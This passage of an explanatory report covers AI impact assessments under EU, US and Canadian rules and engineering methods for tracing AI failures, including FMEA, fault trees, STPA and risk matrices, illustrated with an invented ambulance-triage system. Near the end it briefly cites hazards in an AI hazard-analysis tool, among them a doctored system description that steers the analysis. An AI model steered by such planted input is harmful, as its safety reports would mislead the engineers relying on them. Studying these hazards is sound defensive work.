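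The 2024 text has one large exemption, for AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A city that uses AI to evaluate benefit claims must therefore do the assessment, but the city's water company need not do one for the AI that keeps its pumps within safe limits.

The exemption probably still stands. The Commission's announcement gives no sign that the EU removed it when postponing the duty to December 2027. It refers only to "certain deployers" and leaves the details of who must comply to a draft explanatory notice. The exemption is also reasonable, arguably, because other EU laws require many operators of essential services to plan for disruption, and a fundamental rights questionnaire is poorly suited to assessing a pump. But those laws do not focus on AI, so someone at the water company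 still has to realise, without a prompt from Article 27, that a model could keep running while giving wrong answers.

### The US memorandum

M-25-21 requires federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy any "high-impact" AI, which broadly means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow this part of it.

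The assessment has seven parts. An agency must:

1. state the purpose and expected benefit, compared with its existing process
2. show that the data and the model suit the purpose
3. document potential impacts on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the impacts of using or not using the AI
4. schedule reassessments, including after significant modifications
5. analyse costs and savings
6. obtain a review from somebody in the agency who did not help develop the system
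7. have the person who accepts the risk sign for it.

The independent review and the signature are strengths because someone outside the project has to look for gaps, their comments must go to the person accepting the risk, and that person can't later claim nobody was responsible. But no part requires the agency to consider what happens if the AI stops. The comparison with the existing process comes closest, because the agency has to look at how staff do the work now. "Not using AI" could also cover an outage, but an agency is more likely to read it as a choice between adopting the system and keeping the current process.

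A separate rule on human oversight covers failure more clearly. When practicable and consistent with their existing practices, agencies must give the AI an appropriate fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. OMB adds that human approval is not always practicable, for example when an AI safety mechanism must act immediately to prevent harm.

A fail-safe prevents harm when a system fails, but it doesn't keep the service running as a fallback would. A railway signal that turns red when it loses its connection is fail-safe because it stops trains from colliding, but the passengers are still stranded. Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco had the same weakness. An agency could meet the rule with a system that simply stops issuing decisions when it fails.

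This matters because the memorandum can itself lead to an outage. If a high-impact use doesn't comply with the required practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. OMB also tells agencies to have a plan for switching off AI that performs badly. These are sensible ways to protect the public, but an agency that has let its manual process lapse would then have to run the service without the AI. The impact assessment would have been the natural place to identify that problem beforehand.

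Dependence does appear in the memorandum as a reason for relaxing the rules. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it each year, and the agency must publish a summary. Even with these conditions, an agency has a stronger case for skipping a safeguard the more it depends on the system. For resilience, such a waiver should also prompt the agency to ask how it came to depend on the system so heavily.

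Small pilots are exempt from the required practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practical. The exemption spares agencies a full assessment of an experiment they may soon abandon, but it also means that staff may already be used to a system by the time anyone assesses it.

### Harm to individuals and loss of service

One way the disability benefit model could fail is by recommending refusal for too many people with a rare illness. All four instruments would lead an assessor to look for this. ISO has a heading for fairness and discrimination. Canada asks whether the department has tested the system for clients with different disabilities. The EU requires an analysis of the groups affected, and the US requires an analysis of civil rights.

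In the other, the model goes down for 15 working days. Suppose 2,000 applications arrive each day, and the department has kept 40 officers who can each decide ten a day by hand. The backlog grows by 1,600 a day and reaches 24,000. If the restored system can handle 2,500 applications a day, it reduces the backlog by only 500 a day, so disabled people are still waiting for money 48 working days, or nearly ten weeks, after the system is fixed.

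Only ISO's template has an entry meant for the consequences of such a failure. Canada's questionnaire asks about a fallback, but the department could truthfully answer yes because it has 40 officers. The department could describe the problem in the EU and US assessments, but they don't ask about it.

There are still good reasons to put individuals' rights first. Managers hear about an outage within hours, but an applicant whom a model has wrongly refused may not know that a model was involved, let alone that it treats others with the same illness the same way. These applicants depend on an assessor to look for the error. Continuity planning can make matters worse for them if it brings a discriminatory system back sooner. Sometimes the AI should stay off after a failure, and people are more likely to conclude this from a rights assessment than from a recovery plan.

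Governments also have other rules for outages. OMB states that M-25-21 does not address general issues with federal information systems, and Canada has a directive on security management. A form that covered everything would be longer, and officials would probably fill it in less carefully.

This division of labour works only if continuity planners and rights assessors talk to each other. Under it, the loss of a service also counts as an administrative problem, even though ten weeks without payment may harm someone living on a disability benefit more than a wrong decision that an officer corrects on appeal in two weeks.

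A small change to the existing forms would help. Canada already asks whether a non-automated alternative exists. It could also ask how many cases a day staff could handle that way, and when they last did it. In the invented department, staff could handle 400 out of 2,000, an answer that is much harder to approve than a "yes".

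## How can engineers trace a failure to its consequences before deployment?

An official form may include a question about what happens if an AI system fails, but it doesn't include a method for answering it. Engineers who build aircraft and reactors have such methods. Four of them are useful for AI, and engineers tend to find different problems with each because the analyses start from different points.

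Suppose an ambulance service plans to use AI to rank its emergency calls. A call-taker types in the caller's answers, and a model scores the call's urgency. A dispatcher sees the waiting patients in order of their scores and sends the next free ambulance. Each year the service receives 2,000 critical calls, meaning calls in which a delay could kill the patient or cause lasting harm. The service and its figures are invented, but two Swedish dispatch centres have tried a similar system.

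| Method | Where engineers start | What they might discover |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Each component | A faulty data link drops half the caller's answers before the model scores them |
| Fault tree | A harm they want to prevent | A harmful delay usually takes two errors, one by the model and one by a dispatcher |
| Event tree | One particular failure | Staff notice a frozen screen but have no practised way to rank calls by hand |
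| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | The people and machines that give instructions | Managers tell dispatchers to follow the ranking, and nobody tells dispatchers when it was wrong |

### Working upward from the components

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers examine how each part of a system could fail. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. A team lists what each component does, how it could fail, the effects and causes of each failure, and how the failure would be detected. The team then scores the failures to decide which to deal with first.

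The ambulance team might begin with the call-taker's form. If a hurried call-taker leaves the breathing question blank, the model scores the call too low, and the dispatcher can notice the error only by reading the notes. The team would then do the same for the data link, the model, the dispatcher's screen and the radio. This is slow, but it makes people examine dull parts of the system they would skip if they thought only about the AI.

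The model itself is harder to break into components. One research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that a large model's functions have no clear boundaries inside it. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* includes a simplified FMEA that treats the AI as one step in a clinic's work and lists three causes of faulty predictions: hardware failure, an unstable model and improper input. For the ambulance service, "unstable model" could cover a missed stroke, trouble with unusual phrasing and a loss of accuracy every flu season, each of which needs a different remedy.

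The scientist was one of 30 people at six companies whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed in 2022 about managing the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Most liked FMEA's structure but worried that it ignored how people would use a system. These were first impressions after an introduction to the method, so they do not show whether FMEA would have found failures the practitioners had missed.

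An FMEA can also miss combinations of failures, because the team usually considers one failure at a time. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a study of faults in software for AI agents, found that failures rarely stay within a single component. In the ambulance service, a blank answer and a tired dispatcher may each be harmless alone, but their separate rows in the table would not show what happens when they occur together.

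### Working downward from the harm

A fault tree is better suited to combinations of events. Engineers choose a harm and work down through the events that could cause it, until they reach events whose likelihood they can estimate. They use an AND gate where all the events below it must happen to cause the one above, and an OR gate where any one of them is enough. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a 1975 US study of reactor accidents was the first to use fault trees and event trees on a large scale.

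For the ambulance service, the harm is a critical patient who waits dangerously long. One branch of the tree has an AND gate: the model under-rates the call, and the dispatcher misses the error. Suppose the model under-rates 1% of critical calls and dispatchers miss 30% of those errors. Then

2,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 6 harmful delays a year.

Another branch might contain only one event, such as a call-taker recording the wrong address. Engineers look for short branches like this because no safeguard would catch the error before it affected the patient.

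Now suppose that after a year of mostly good rankings, dispatchers come to rely on the model and check it less. If they miss 80% of its errors, there are 16 harmful delays, even though the model is exactly as accurate as before. A model with half the error rate would still leave 8, which is more than the original 6. To get back to 6, the service would need a model that under-rated no more than 0.375% of critical calls. (None of this shows whether the service is better off without the model. For that, it would have to know how many critical calls its staff under-rate on their own.)

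The trial in Sweden suggests how much a ranking can influence dispatchers. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied 1,245 occasions when an ambulance became free while two or more lower-priority patients were waiting. A computer decided at random whether to show the dispatcher which patient the model ranked as most at risk. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to that patient 54.0% of the time when they couldn't see the model's choice and 80.9% of the time when they could. The median time they took to send the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96 when they could see the choice.

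The screen also showed whether the model was confident. Dispatchers followed the model 81.7% of the time when it was confident and 80.3% when it wasn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet the model's choices were noticeably better when it was confident.

Following the model probably helped patients. The sickest patient got the first ambulance in 68.3% of cases with the model's advice and 62.5% without it, although the difference is on the edge of statistical significance. If engineers measure how carefully dispatchers judge calls before the model is introduced, they can't assume in a fault tree that the figure will hold afterwards. This doesn't mean the miss rate would rise to 80%, because agreeing with a model more often is not the same as overlooking its mistakes, and none of these patients was in the highest-priority group.

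### Errors that are not independent

Workload can also make the model and the dispatcher fail together. Dispatchers interviewed for *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* reported that high workload made them feel they had to keep calls short and gave them less chance to consult colleagues. In an earlier study in Oslo, dispatchers who failed to recognise a stroke had assessed the patient for a median of 55 seconds. On a busy night, the ambulance model would probably receive poorer information when the dispatcher had the least time to notice its mistakes.

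Multiplying average rates can underestimate harm when the model and the dispatchers make more mistakes at the same times. Suppose half the critical calls arrive during quiet hours, when the model under-rates 0.5% of them and dispatchers miss 10% of those errors. The other half arrive during busy hours, when the model under-rates 1.5% and dispatchers miss 50% of the errors. The averages are still 1% and 30%, so an engineer who multiplied them would again predict 6 harmful delays. The correct total is 8, with 0.5 in the quiet hours and 7.5 in the busy ones.

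Jackson and colleagues found that most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent, and that this is rarely justified. Checking every pair of inputs for a relationship is laborious, because five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45. An ambulance service could start with the pairs that share an obvious cause, such as a busy night, a power cut or a misleading answer from the caller.

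Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a model that has stopped learning repeats a wrong answer whenever it receives the same input. Engineers can give it a probability of failure only because they can't predict which inputs it will receive. If callers from one district describe chest pain in words the model misinterprets, it will keep underestimating how urgent their calls are.

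Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, used a fault tree in reverse to work out how accurate an image-recognition model has to be in an aircraft system that warns pilots when they approach a no-entry sign on the ground. An earlier fault tree had allowed the system to miss a sign on at most four flights in 10,000. Pai halved that to get a limit for each sign, because an aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, and used the result to set limits on the model's errors. The system has 12 images in which to spot each sign, but if snow covers half the sign, these are not 12 separate chances, because every image shows the same snow.

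The ambulance service could do the same calculation. If it could accept four harmful delays a year and expected dispatchers to miss 80% of errors, the model could under-rate at most 0.25% of critical calls. To be 95% confident of that, the service would need to test about 1,200 critical calls, more than seven months' worth, without finding an error. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the same difficulty with the components that detect a car's surroundings, because the reliable ones fail so rarely that engineers need large amounts of data to estimate their failure rate.

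When data are scarce, a range shows the uncertainty better than a single number. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) presents a formal method in which engineers replace each exact probability with a range of more and less plausible values. The ambulance service could simply calculate the result at both ends of a range. If dispatchers might miss 20% to 80% of the model's errors, the service should expect between 4 and 16 harmful delays.

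### Following a failure forward

An event tree starts with a failure and branches at each point where something could limit the damage. Suppose the ambulance ranking freezes, so the screen keeps showing an old order while new calls come in. The first branch is whether staff notice within five minutes, and the second is whether they can then rank the calls by hand. Suppose they notice in time in 90% of cases, and ranking by hand works in 80% of those.

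| Do staff notice quickly? | Can they rank by hand? | Share of freezes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 72% | A few minutes of confusion |
| Yes | No | 18% | Ambulances go out in the order people called |
| No | They don't try | 10% | New critical calls wait unseen |

Managers might respond to a frozen screen by buying an alarm. A perfect alarm would reduce bad outcomes from 28% of freezes to 20%, but perfecting the manual method would reduce them to 10%, so practice would help more. A fault tree built around a single harm could easily obscure this, because its top event would be a dangerous delay, whatever its cause. The event tree shows the different consequences separately. For example, patients whom staff serve in the order they called will at least get an ambulance.

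The tree doesn't show why the screen froze, and it covers only the failures someone thought to start from. Its yes-or-no branches are also crude, since staff might rank calls by hand well for an hour but badly after four hours. The branches can also depend on each other, as events in a fault tree can. For example, staff who are too busy to notice a frozen screen are also too busy to rank calls by hand.

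### Unsafe instructions and missing feedback

FMEA, fault trees and event trees are all designed around something going wrong, but patients can also be harmed when every component works as intended. STPA, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed with John Thomas, is meant to catch these cases. It treats safety as a matter of control: who or what gives instructions, and what information they get back.

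Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Next they draw a diagram of the instructions and feedback in the system. For each instruction, they consider when it would be unsafe to give it, leave it out, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they work out why each of these might happen.

In the ambulance service, managers instruct dispatchers, and dispatchers instruct crews. Suppose managers require dispatchers to follow the AI's ranking unless they write down a reason. The rule makes decisions consistent and leaves a record, but on a busy night nobody has a minute to write a reason. Dispatchers may then follow the ranking without doing the check that the fault tree relied on.

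The diagram would also show that crews learn how ill each patient really was, but this information never gets back to the dispatcher. So a dispatcher who accepts a low score for a patient with a heart attack never finds out, and has no reason to doubt the next score. A fault tree can show what happens if the miss rate rises from 30% to 80%, while STPA can help explain why it would rise and suggest telling dispatchers each week which calls the model got wrong as a remedy.

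Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (*From Silos to Systems*, 2024) tried STPA on three kinds of AI: a sepsis warning for premature babies, an automatic insulin controller and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They studied published work and talked to developers or users of each. The basic steps still applied, but the analysts had to change some details. For instance, the sepsis warning is meant only to advise doctors, but if a hospital makes its use compulsory, the warning constrains what they do and should appear in the diagram as something that gives instructions.

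They also found that harm can arise when developers retrain or update an AI model, or users find new purposes for it, faster than an organisation revises its safeguards. Conventional STPA doesn't usually consider this cause because it assumes a system's abilities are fixed. The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. This is reasonable evidence that a trained analyst can use STPA on AI, but it doesn't show how many of the hazards would turn into real failures or whether another analyst would have found the same ones.

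Later work points to similar problems. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* applies STPA to doctors who use AI to help with diagnosis. It looks for incomplete feedback, misleading explanations and over-reliance as possible causes of unsafe decisions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. It also describes a convenient way to turn a hazard into a requirement by reversing it. If the hazard is that a critical call sits unreviewed at the bottom of the list, the requirement is that a person must review every call that has waited for, say, five minutes.

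STPA is harder for an organisation to use than FMEA. The practitioners in the 2022 interviews thought it would need closer coordination between teams, and many already knew something like FMEA but found STPA unfamiliar. In radiotherapy, where hospitals have long used such methods, people often combine them. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found 11 studies that used fault trees, nine of them alongside FMEA, and six that used STPA. A small ambulance service might do best to sketch the STPA diagram first, since it includes the managers and crews, and then use FMEA on the most important technical parts.

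### No complete list of failures

All four methods are limited to the failures engineers think of. Successive reviews of the Radiation Planning Assistant, software from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas that plans radiotherapy automatically, kept finding more. According to Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, experts first identified 68 possible failures in one type of treatment plan. A later team examined the wider process and listed 290, of which 126 were unique to automation. Nair and colleagues then found 79 more.

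Lists of real failures can help developers check for any that their team has forgotten. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classifies the failures of AI agents using 397 records from published research and 1,196 episodes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems. This classification is likely to have the same gaps as the incident databases.

Probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates both the likelihood and the severity of harm, normally depends on fault trees, event trees and records of past failures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why these methods are hard to apply to modern AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their known failure rates, but can't divide a neural network that way. The model's behaviour may also change with each update,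 and an advanced system might fail in ways its designers never considered.

To search for hazards more systematically, assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can reach and the parts of society it could affect. They trace possible harms forward from the AI and backward from the damage. They estimate probabilities in broad bands rather than exact values, and each band may span a factor of ten. They also record the evidence and assumptions behind every choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

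Wisakanto and colleagues designed this method for general-purpose AI and harms to whole societies, so it is far more than an ambulance service needs. Its practice of writing down assumptions is still worth copying. If the fault tree's 30% came from a week of observation before the model was in use, whoever reads the tree two years later should know that. The method's wide bands would be less useful, because a rise from 20 harmful delays to 80 could leave the service in the same band.

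Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts on catastrophic risks from AI, warn that many current estimates of these risks may be lower bounds because they add up only the scenarios that somebody listed. They also note that nobody can check such estimates against outcomes, since the catastrophes haven't happened. They suggest building several models on different assumptions. If the same protective measure ranks first in all of them, that result is useful even when their estimates of the risk differ.

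The ambulance service is in a much better position, because it handles critical calls every day. It can compare its predicted 6 delays with what crews find, and revise the tree if the real figure is 11. It would have to keep doing so as the model changes, because the old error rate is only a guess about the new model. During the Swedish trial, a committee monitored how well the scores matched patients' condition on arrival. Early on, the committee suspected that the model was getting worse, and the researchers retrained it. They retrained it again when the second dispatch centre joined.

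### Planted errors, simulations and exercises

Engineers can measure some of the numbers in a fault tree before launch by causing failures on purpose, which is called fault injection. For example, they may disconnect a data link to see how the software behaves, or give people wrong results to see whether they notice.

In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant to produce plans for 20 prostate cancer patients, deliberately entering wrong information for five of them. The dose was too high in some of these cases, and the margin was too small in four. The margin is the extra tissue around the target that the beam covers in case the patient moves or the aim is slightly off. When it was too small, the software made a plan that met its dose targets for the wrong area, so the results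 looked normal. Five medical physicists reviewed the plans without knowing what the test was about.

The five physicists caught most of the wrong doses. Two of them never commented on margins and missed all four margin errors. The other three caught all four but also flagged many correct margins, and the best of them cleared only 63% of the correct plans. Labelling the plans as standard or non-standard made no difference.

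An engineer could put the average miss rate for margins, 40%, into a fault tree, but that rate doesn't match any of the five reviewers, so the chance of a miss depends on who is on duty. False alarms matter too, because a clinic that gets a warning about nearly every plan will soon stop acting on the warnings. The test was small, all the reviewers worked at one institution, and the planted errors were human entries rather than mistakes by the AI. Even so, it showed that the clinic could not count on human review to catch this kind of error.

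The ambulance service could run a similar test in its training room, using recordings of old calls. If it planted 50 wrongly low scores and dispatchers missed 15, the true miss rate would probably lie between about 17% and 43%. That range is wide, but it would rule out a miss rate of 80%. The planted errors should be rare among the correct scores, or dispatchers will become more suspicious than usual. The service should also repeat the test after a year, when dispatchers have had time to get used to the model.

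Simulation is useful for events too rare or dangerous to stage. Before their trial, Spangler and colleagues took random pairs of past patients and checked which one the model would have put first. It picked the sicker patient 70.3% of the time, compared with 65.3% for dispatchers in a pilot study. In the trial, the gain was 5.8 percentage points, close to the five that the simulation implied. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the simulation did not include dispatchers, and real dispatchers overruled the model about one time in five.

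A fuller simulation could replay a year of past calls in a computer model of the ambulance fleet, lower the scores of 1% of the critical calls, and measure how long those patients wait. An under-rated patient might get an ambulance at once on a quiet night, when nobody else needs it, but the same error could add an hour's wait on New Year's Eve. The simulation would replace the fault tree's 6 delays with a range of waiting times, some harmless and some probably fatal.

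Scenario exercises need no software. Dispatchers, managers and the supplier meet and imagine that the ranking has frozen at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Each person explains what they would do, minute by minute. They may discover that the supplier's helpline opens at eight, or that two people each thought the other would take charge. In a real failure, people may not do what they say they would, so the service should also test the important steps on a real shift.

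### Language models as a source of scenarios

Since people overlook failures, several researchers have asked language models to suggest some. The 79 additions to the Radiation Planning Assistant's list came from such suggestions. Members of Nair and colleagues' team each used one of four language models, with whatever instructions they liked, and together collected 190 suggestions. They discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates. Experts rated the rest and judged three to be high-risk.

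All three concerned responsibility. Staff might skip a check because they assumed the software had done it, leave it to a colleague, or find that nobody was responsible for approving the organ outlines. Two groups of users in South Africa thought their own procedures made this unlikely, but agreed that staff could become complacent if they believed the software had already checked everything.

This result is promising, with some reservations. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the top-rated failure closely resembles one from an earlier list, but argue that its cause is different. No comparison group of experts looked again without AI, so some of the new failures might have come simply from the second look. On average, the language models also rated the risks about three times as high as the experts did. But the models included ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since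 overtaken, so a team that repeated the exercise now might get better suggestions.

Generated scenarios are easier to check if they are tied to real events. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that uses incident reports to NASA. An analyst can request, for example, a scenario in which an airliner is damaged on its final approach in clear weather, and examine the evidence behind it. In radiotherapy, *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* combines a shared database of failures with an AI assistant. Professionals in several countries found it easy to use. Its developers still want stronger protection against invented answers, and they have not yet tested whether it improves hospitals' risk analysis.

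Invented numbers may be the greater danger, because they look like an expert's. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared engineering documents written by language models with documents written by human experts. The best of the AI's work closely resembled the experts', but it contained unsupported estimates, set requirements too early and specified too much detail. A language model asked to complete the ambulance fault tree could easily invent a miss rate of 30%, and readers would not know that dispatchers had never been tested.

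The tool that generates the scenarios can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis and the engineers who run it. The hazards included an unlogged request to the model, a doctored system description that steered the analysis, and a report emailed while the tool's own checks were still showing errors.

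## How are severity and likelihood rated?

Tracing failures can produce a list of hundreds, as it did for the Radiation Planning Assistant, which is more than any hospital can deal with at once. Assessors therefore rate each failure by how bad it would be and how likely it is, and start with those that rank highest. The ranking can depend on the arithmetic they use to combine the two ratings.

### What makes a failure severe

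A failure can be grave in one respect and minor in another. Suppose the ambulance service also uses AI to send out bills. Three of its possible failures might look like this:

| | The model ranks a stroke call too low | The ranking freezes for an hour | The billing AI overcharges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of harm | Death or lasting disability | Longer waits, a few of them dangerous | A few hundred dollars each |
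| People affected | One | Everyone who calls in that hour | 3,000 |
| Duration | Permanent | An hour, plus the time to clear the queue | Four months, until somebody complains |
| Reversibility | None | None for patients who got worse | Full, with refunds |
| Who bears it | Often callers who struggle to describe symptoms | Whoever happens to call | Mainly people with no savings |

Most scales reduce all of this to one rating. The *Risk Assessment Matrix* from NIFC, the centre that coordinates wildfire fighting in the US, has four classes of severity. "Catastrophic" means deaths or the loss of the system, "critical" means severe injury or major damage, "marginal" means minor injury or damage, and "negligible" covers anything less. These classes suit accidents with equipment, but they put one death and fifty deaths in the same class. A ten-week wait for a benefit would also count as negligible,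 even if it affected thousands of disabled people, because nobody was injured.

NIFC's likelihood scale runs from "frequent" to "improbable" and defines each class both for a single item and for a whole fleet. A failure that is "likely to occur sometime" in one item will occur several times across the fleet. AI suppliers and their customers need the same distinction. A hospital with one sepsis alert and a supplier serving 731 hospitals could correctly rate the likelihood of the same failure very differently.

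Words such as "remote" also mean different things to different people. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives numerical alternatives, such as a chance of between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 per year at one site, or a severity of one to ten "Fatalities and Weighted Injuries". Numbers make it easier to tell whether two assessors disagree. They don't help much if neither has any data, and a count of deaths and injuries leaves out financial loss, loss of dignity and unequal treatment.

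### The risk priority number

In failure mode and effects analysis, teams traditionally scored each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is for existing checks to catch, with 10 the hardest). They multiplied the three scores to get a risk priority number.

Suppose a fault in the ambulance software can swap two patients' scores. This could kill someone, so its severity is rated 10, but it is rare and an automatic check nearly always catches it, so likelihood and difficulty of detection are each rated 2. The product is 40. A second fault, which makes the dispatcher's map load slowly, is rated 4, 5 and 5. Its product is 100, so a team working down the list would fix the map first.

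Multiplying the scores gives no good reason to fix the map first, though that could still be the right decision. The scores rank failures but don't measure how much worse one is than another. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. If the team numbered the top class 30 instead of 10, the failures would stay in the same order of severity, but the swapped scores would get 120 and come before the map.

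Ties are common too, since the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings multiply to only 120 different scores. Quality Digest (2020) describes two manufacturing faults that both score 240. One is rated 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and the few faulty items that escape inspection can kill a customer. The other is rated 3, 8 and 10 and can cause only minor annoyance. Car makers' older guidance dealt with this by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its overall score.

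The industry had doubts about the risk priority number for years. In 2009, a standard from the engineering body SAE International played down the practice of acting on any failure whose number exceeded a set threshold. In 2019, the US and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the number with an "action priority", as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains. At first the bodies had only wanted to align their rating tables, because suppliers to both European and North American car makers had to use two sets. The SAE International (2021) revision also introduced action priority.

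The team still scores severity, occurrence and detection, but looks up the combination in a table instead of multiplying them. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. According to Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a help page for FMEA software, a "high" result means the team must recommend an action or record why existing controls are good enough.

This is an improvement, because people chose the priorities after thinking about the combinations. But a lethal failure can still get a low priority if it is rare enough. An ambulance service that wants to look at every failure that could kill a patient should keep the old exception for severities of 9 and 10.

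The detection score is worth keeping for AI in some form, because it is the only one of the three scores that would rank silent degradation above an equally likely and equally harmful outage.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, usually shown by a colour from green to red. Matrices are popular with governments and companies, but *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions. It also showed mathematically that they can make decisions worse.

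Suppose the ambulance service uses the simplest possible matrix. A failure counts as likely if it has at least a 50% chance of happening in a year, and as severe if it would delay at least 50 critical patients, out of a maximum of 100. A failure rates high if it is both likely and severe, medium if it is only one of these, and low if it is neither.

| Failure | Chance in a year | Patients delayed if it happens | Average delayed per year | Matrix rating |
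|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screen freezes | 70% | 5 | 3.5 | Medium |
| An update makes the model worse | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| The supplier is offline for days | 5% | 70 | 3.5 | Medium |

The update ranks last, although on average it would delay four times as many patients as either of the others. For the update and the frozen screen, this ranking is worse than choosing at random, which would be right half the time.

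The matrix fails here even though it passes one of Cox's basic tests, which is that every failure rated high must have greater average harm than every failure rated low. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains this test. The errors come from the medium cells, and they are worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that likelier failures tend to be milder. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in that situation, which is probably common because organisations quickly fix failures that are both frequent and severe. The failures that remain are mostly frequent and minor or rare and severe.

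Cox's other objections apply more widely. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They also give the same rating to very different risks. In the ambulance matrix, "low" covers both a 1% chance of delaying one patient and a 49% chance of delaying 49, though the second would delay about 2,400 times as many patients on average. Two people can also put the same risk in opposite categories, because they have to interpret vague labels for uncertain consequences.

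Badly designed matrices add errors. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, reported on a review of published matrices. Most of the matrices were coloured inconsistently, so that some red cells represented lower risks than yellow ones.

Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a way to run a meeting. He says they keep a workshop on track, make priorities more consistent, and provoke discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. He agrees that inexperienced or biased people can get misleading ratings from them. He replies to Cox that studying a poorly defined matrix apart from the information people put into it doesn't reflect real-world results. He compares such a study to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which shows little about how patients use the drug.

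He is right that better design helps, but finer bands make errors smaller without removing them. If the ambulance service divided each axis into four equal bands, the update would fall in the second band on both, and managers could rate that cell above the cells for the other two failures. But they would then rate a 26% chance of delaying 26 patients above a 24% chance of delaying 74, even though the second would delay more than twice as many patients on average.

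Design also affects how well people read a matrix. *The Risk Matrix*, from the Winton Centre, describes a version whose cells get bigger as the risk increases, a design the UK government used in its 2020 National Risk Register. Members of the public who used this version to judge which risks were worse got 11 of 18 questions right. If each question compared two risks, they would have got about nine right by guessing.

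The defence is strongest where nobody has figures like those in the table. A dispatcher who hears a manager rate a bad update "low" may object that the last one caused trouble for a week, and the service learns something it would have missed. That benefit comes from the conversation, so the service should record what people said as well as the colour they agreed on. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, argues that time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping possible accidents and checking that the critical controls work. Cox's objections seem decisive when the ratings are used to divide up a budget.

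### Rating each right separately

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, avoids overall scores. He describes his method in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note written in May 2026 for the European Commission's research ethics team. In it, he advises scientists who apply for EU research money. The note is not official EU guidance and is separate from the Commission's draft questionnaire for Article 27.

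An assessor takes one right at a time, such as privacy or equal treatment, and rates four things as low, medium, high or very high:

- how probable the harm is
- how many people it could reach
- how grave it would be
- how hard it would be to put right.

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) explained in an earlier version that the first two determine likelihood and the other two determine severity. Likelihood and severity together give the level of risk to that right. The assessor rates each right separately and never averages the results or turns them into a number, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, uses a closely related model that Mantelero helped develop. In October 2026 it released a free desktop tool for rating each right, according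 to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026).

Mantelero rejects averages mainly because protecting one right can't compensate for violating another. In credit scoring, his example, a bank may protect applicants' data perfectly and still discriminate against them.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose the disability benefit model poses a very high risk to equal treatment, because it wrongly refuses people with a rare illness, and a low risk to four other rights. If the levels are scored from 1 (low) to 4 (very high), the average is 1.6. Another system with a medium risk to all five rights averages 2, so it looks worse. The department could lower the first system's average to 1.3 without changing the model, by assessing five more rights that it hardly affects.

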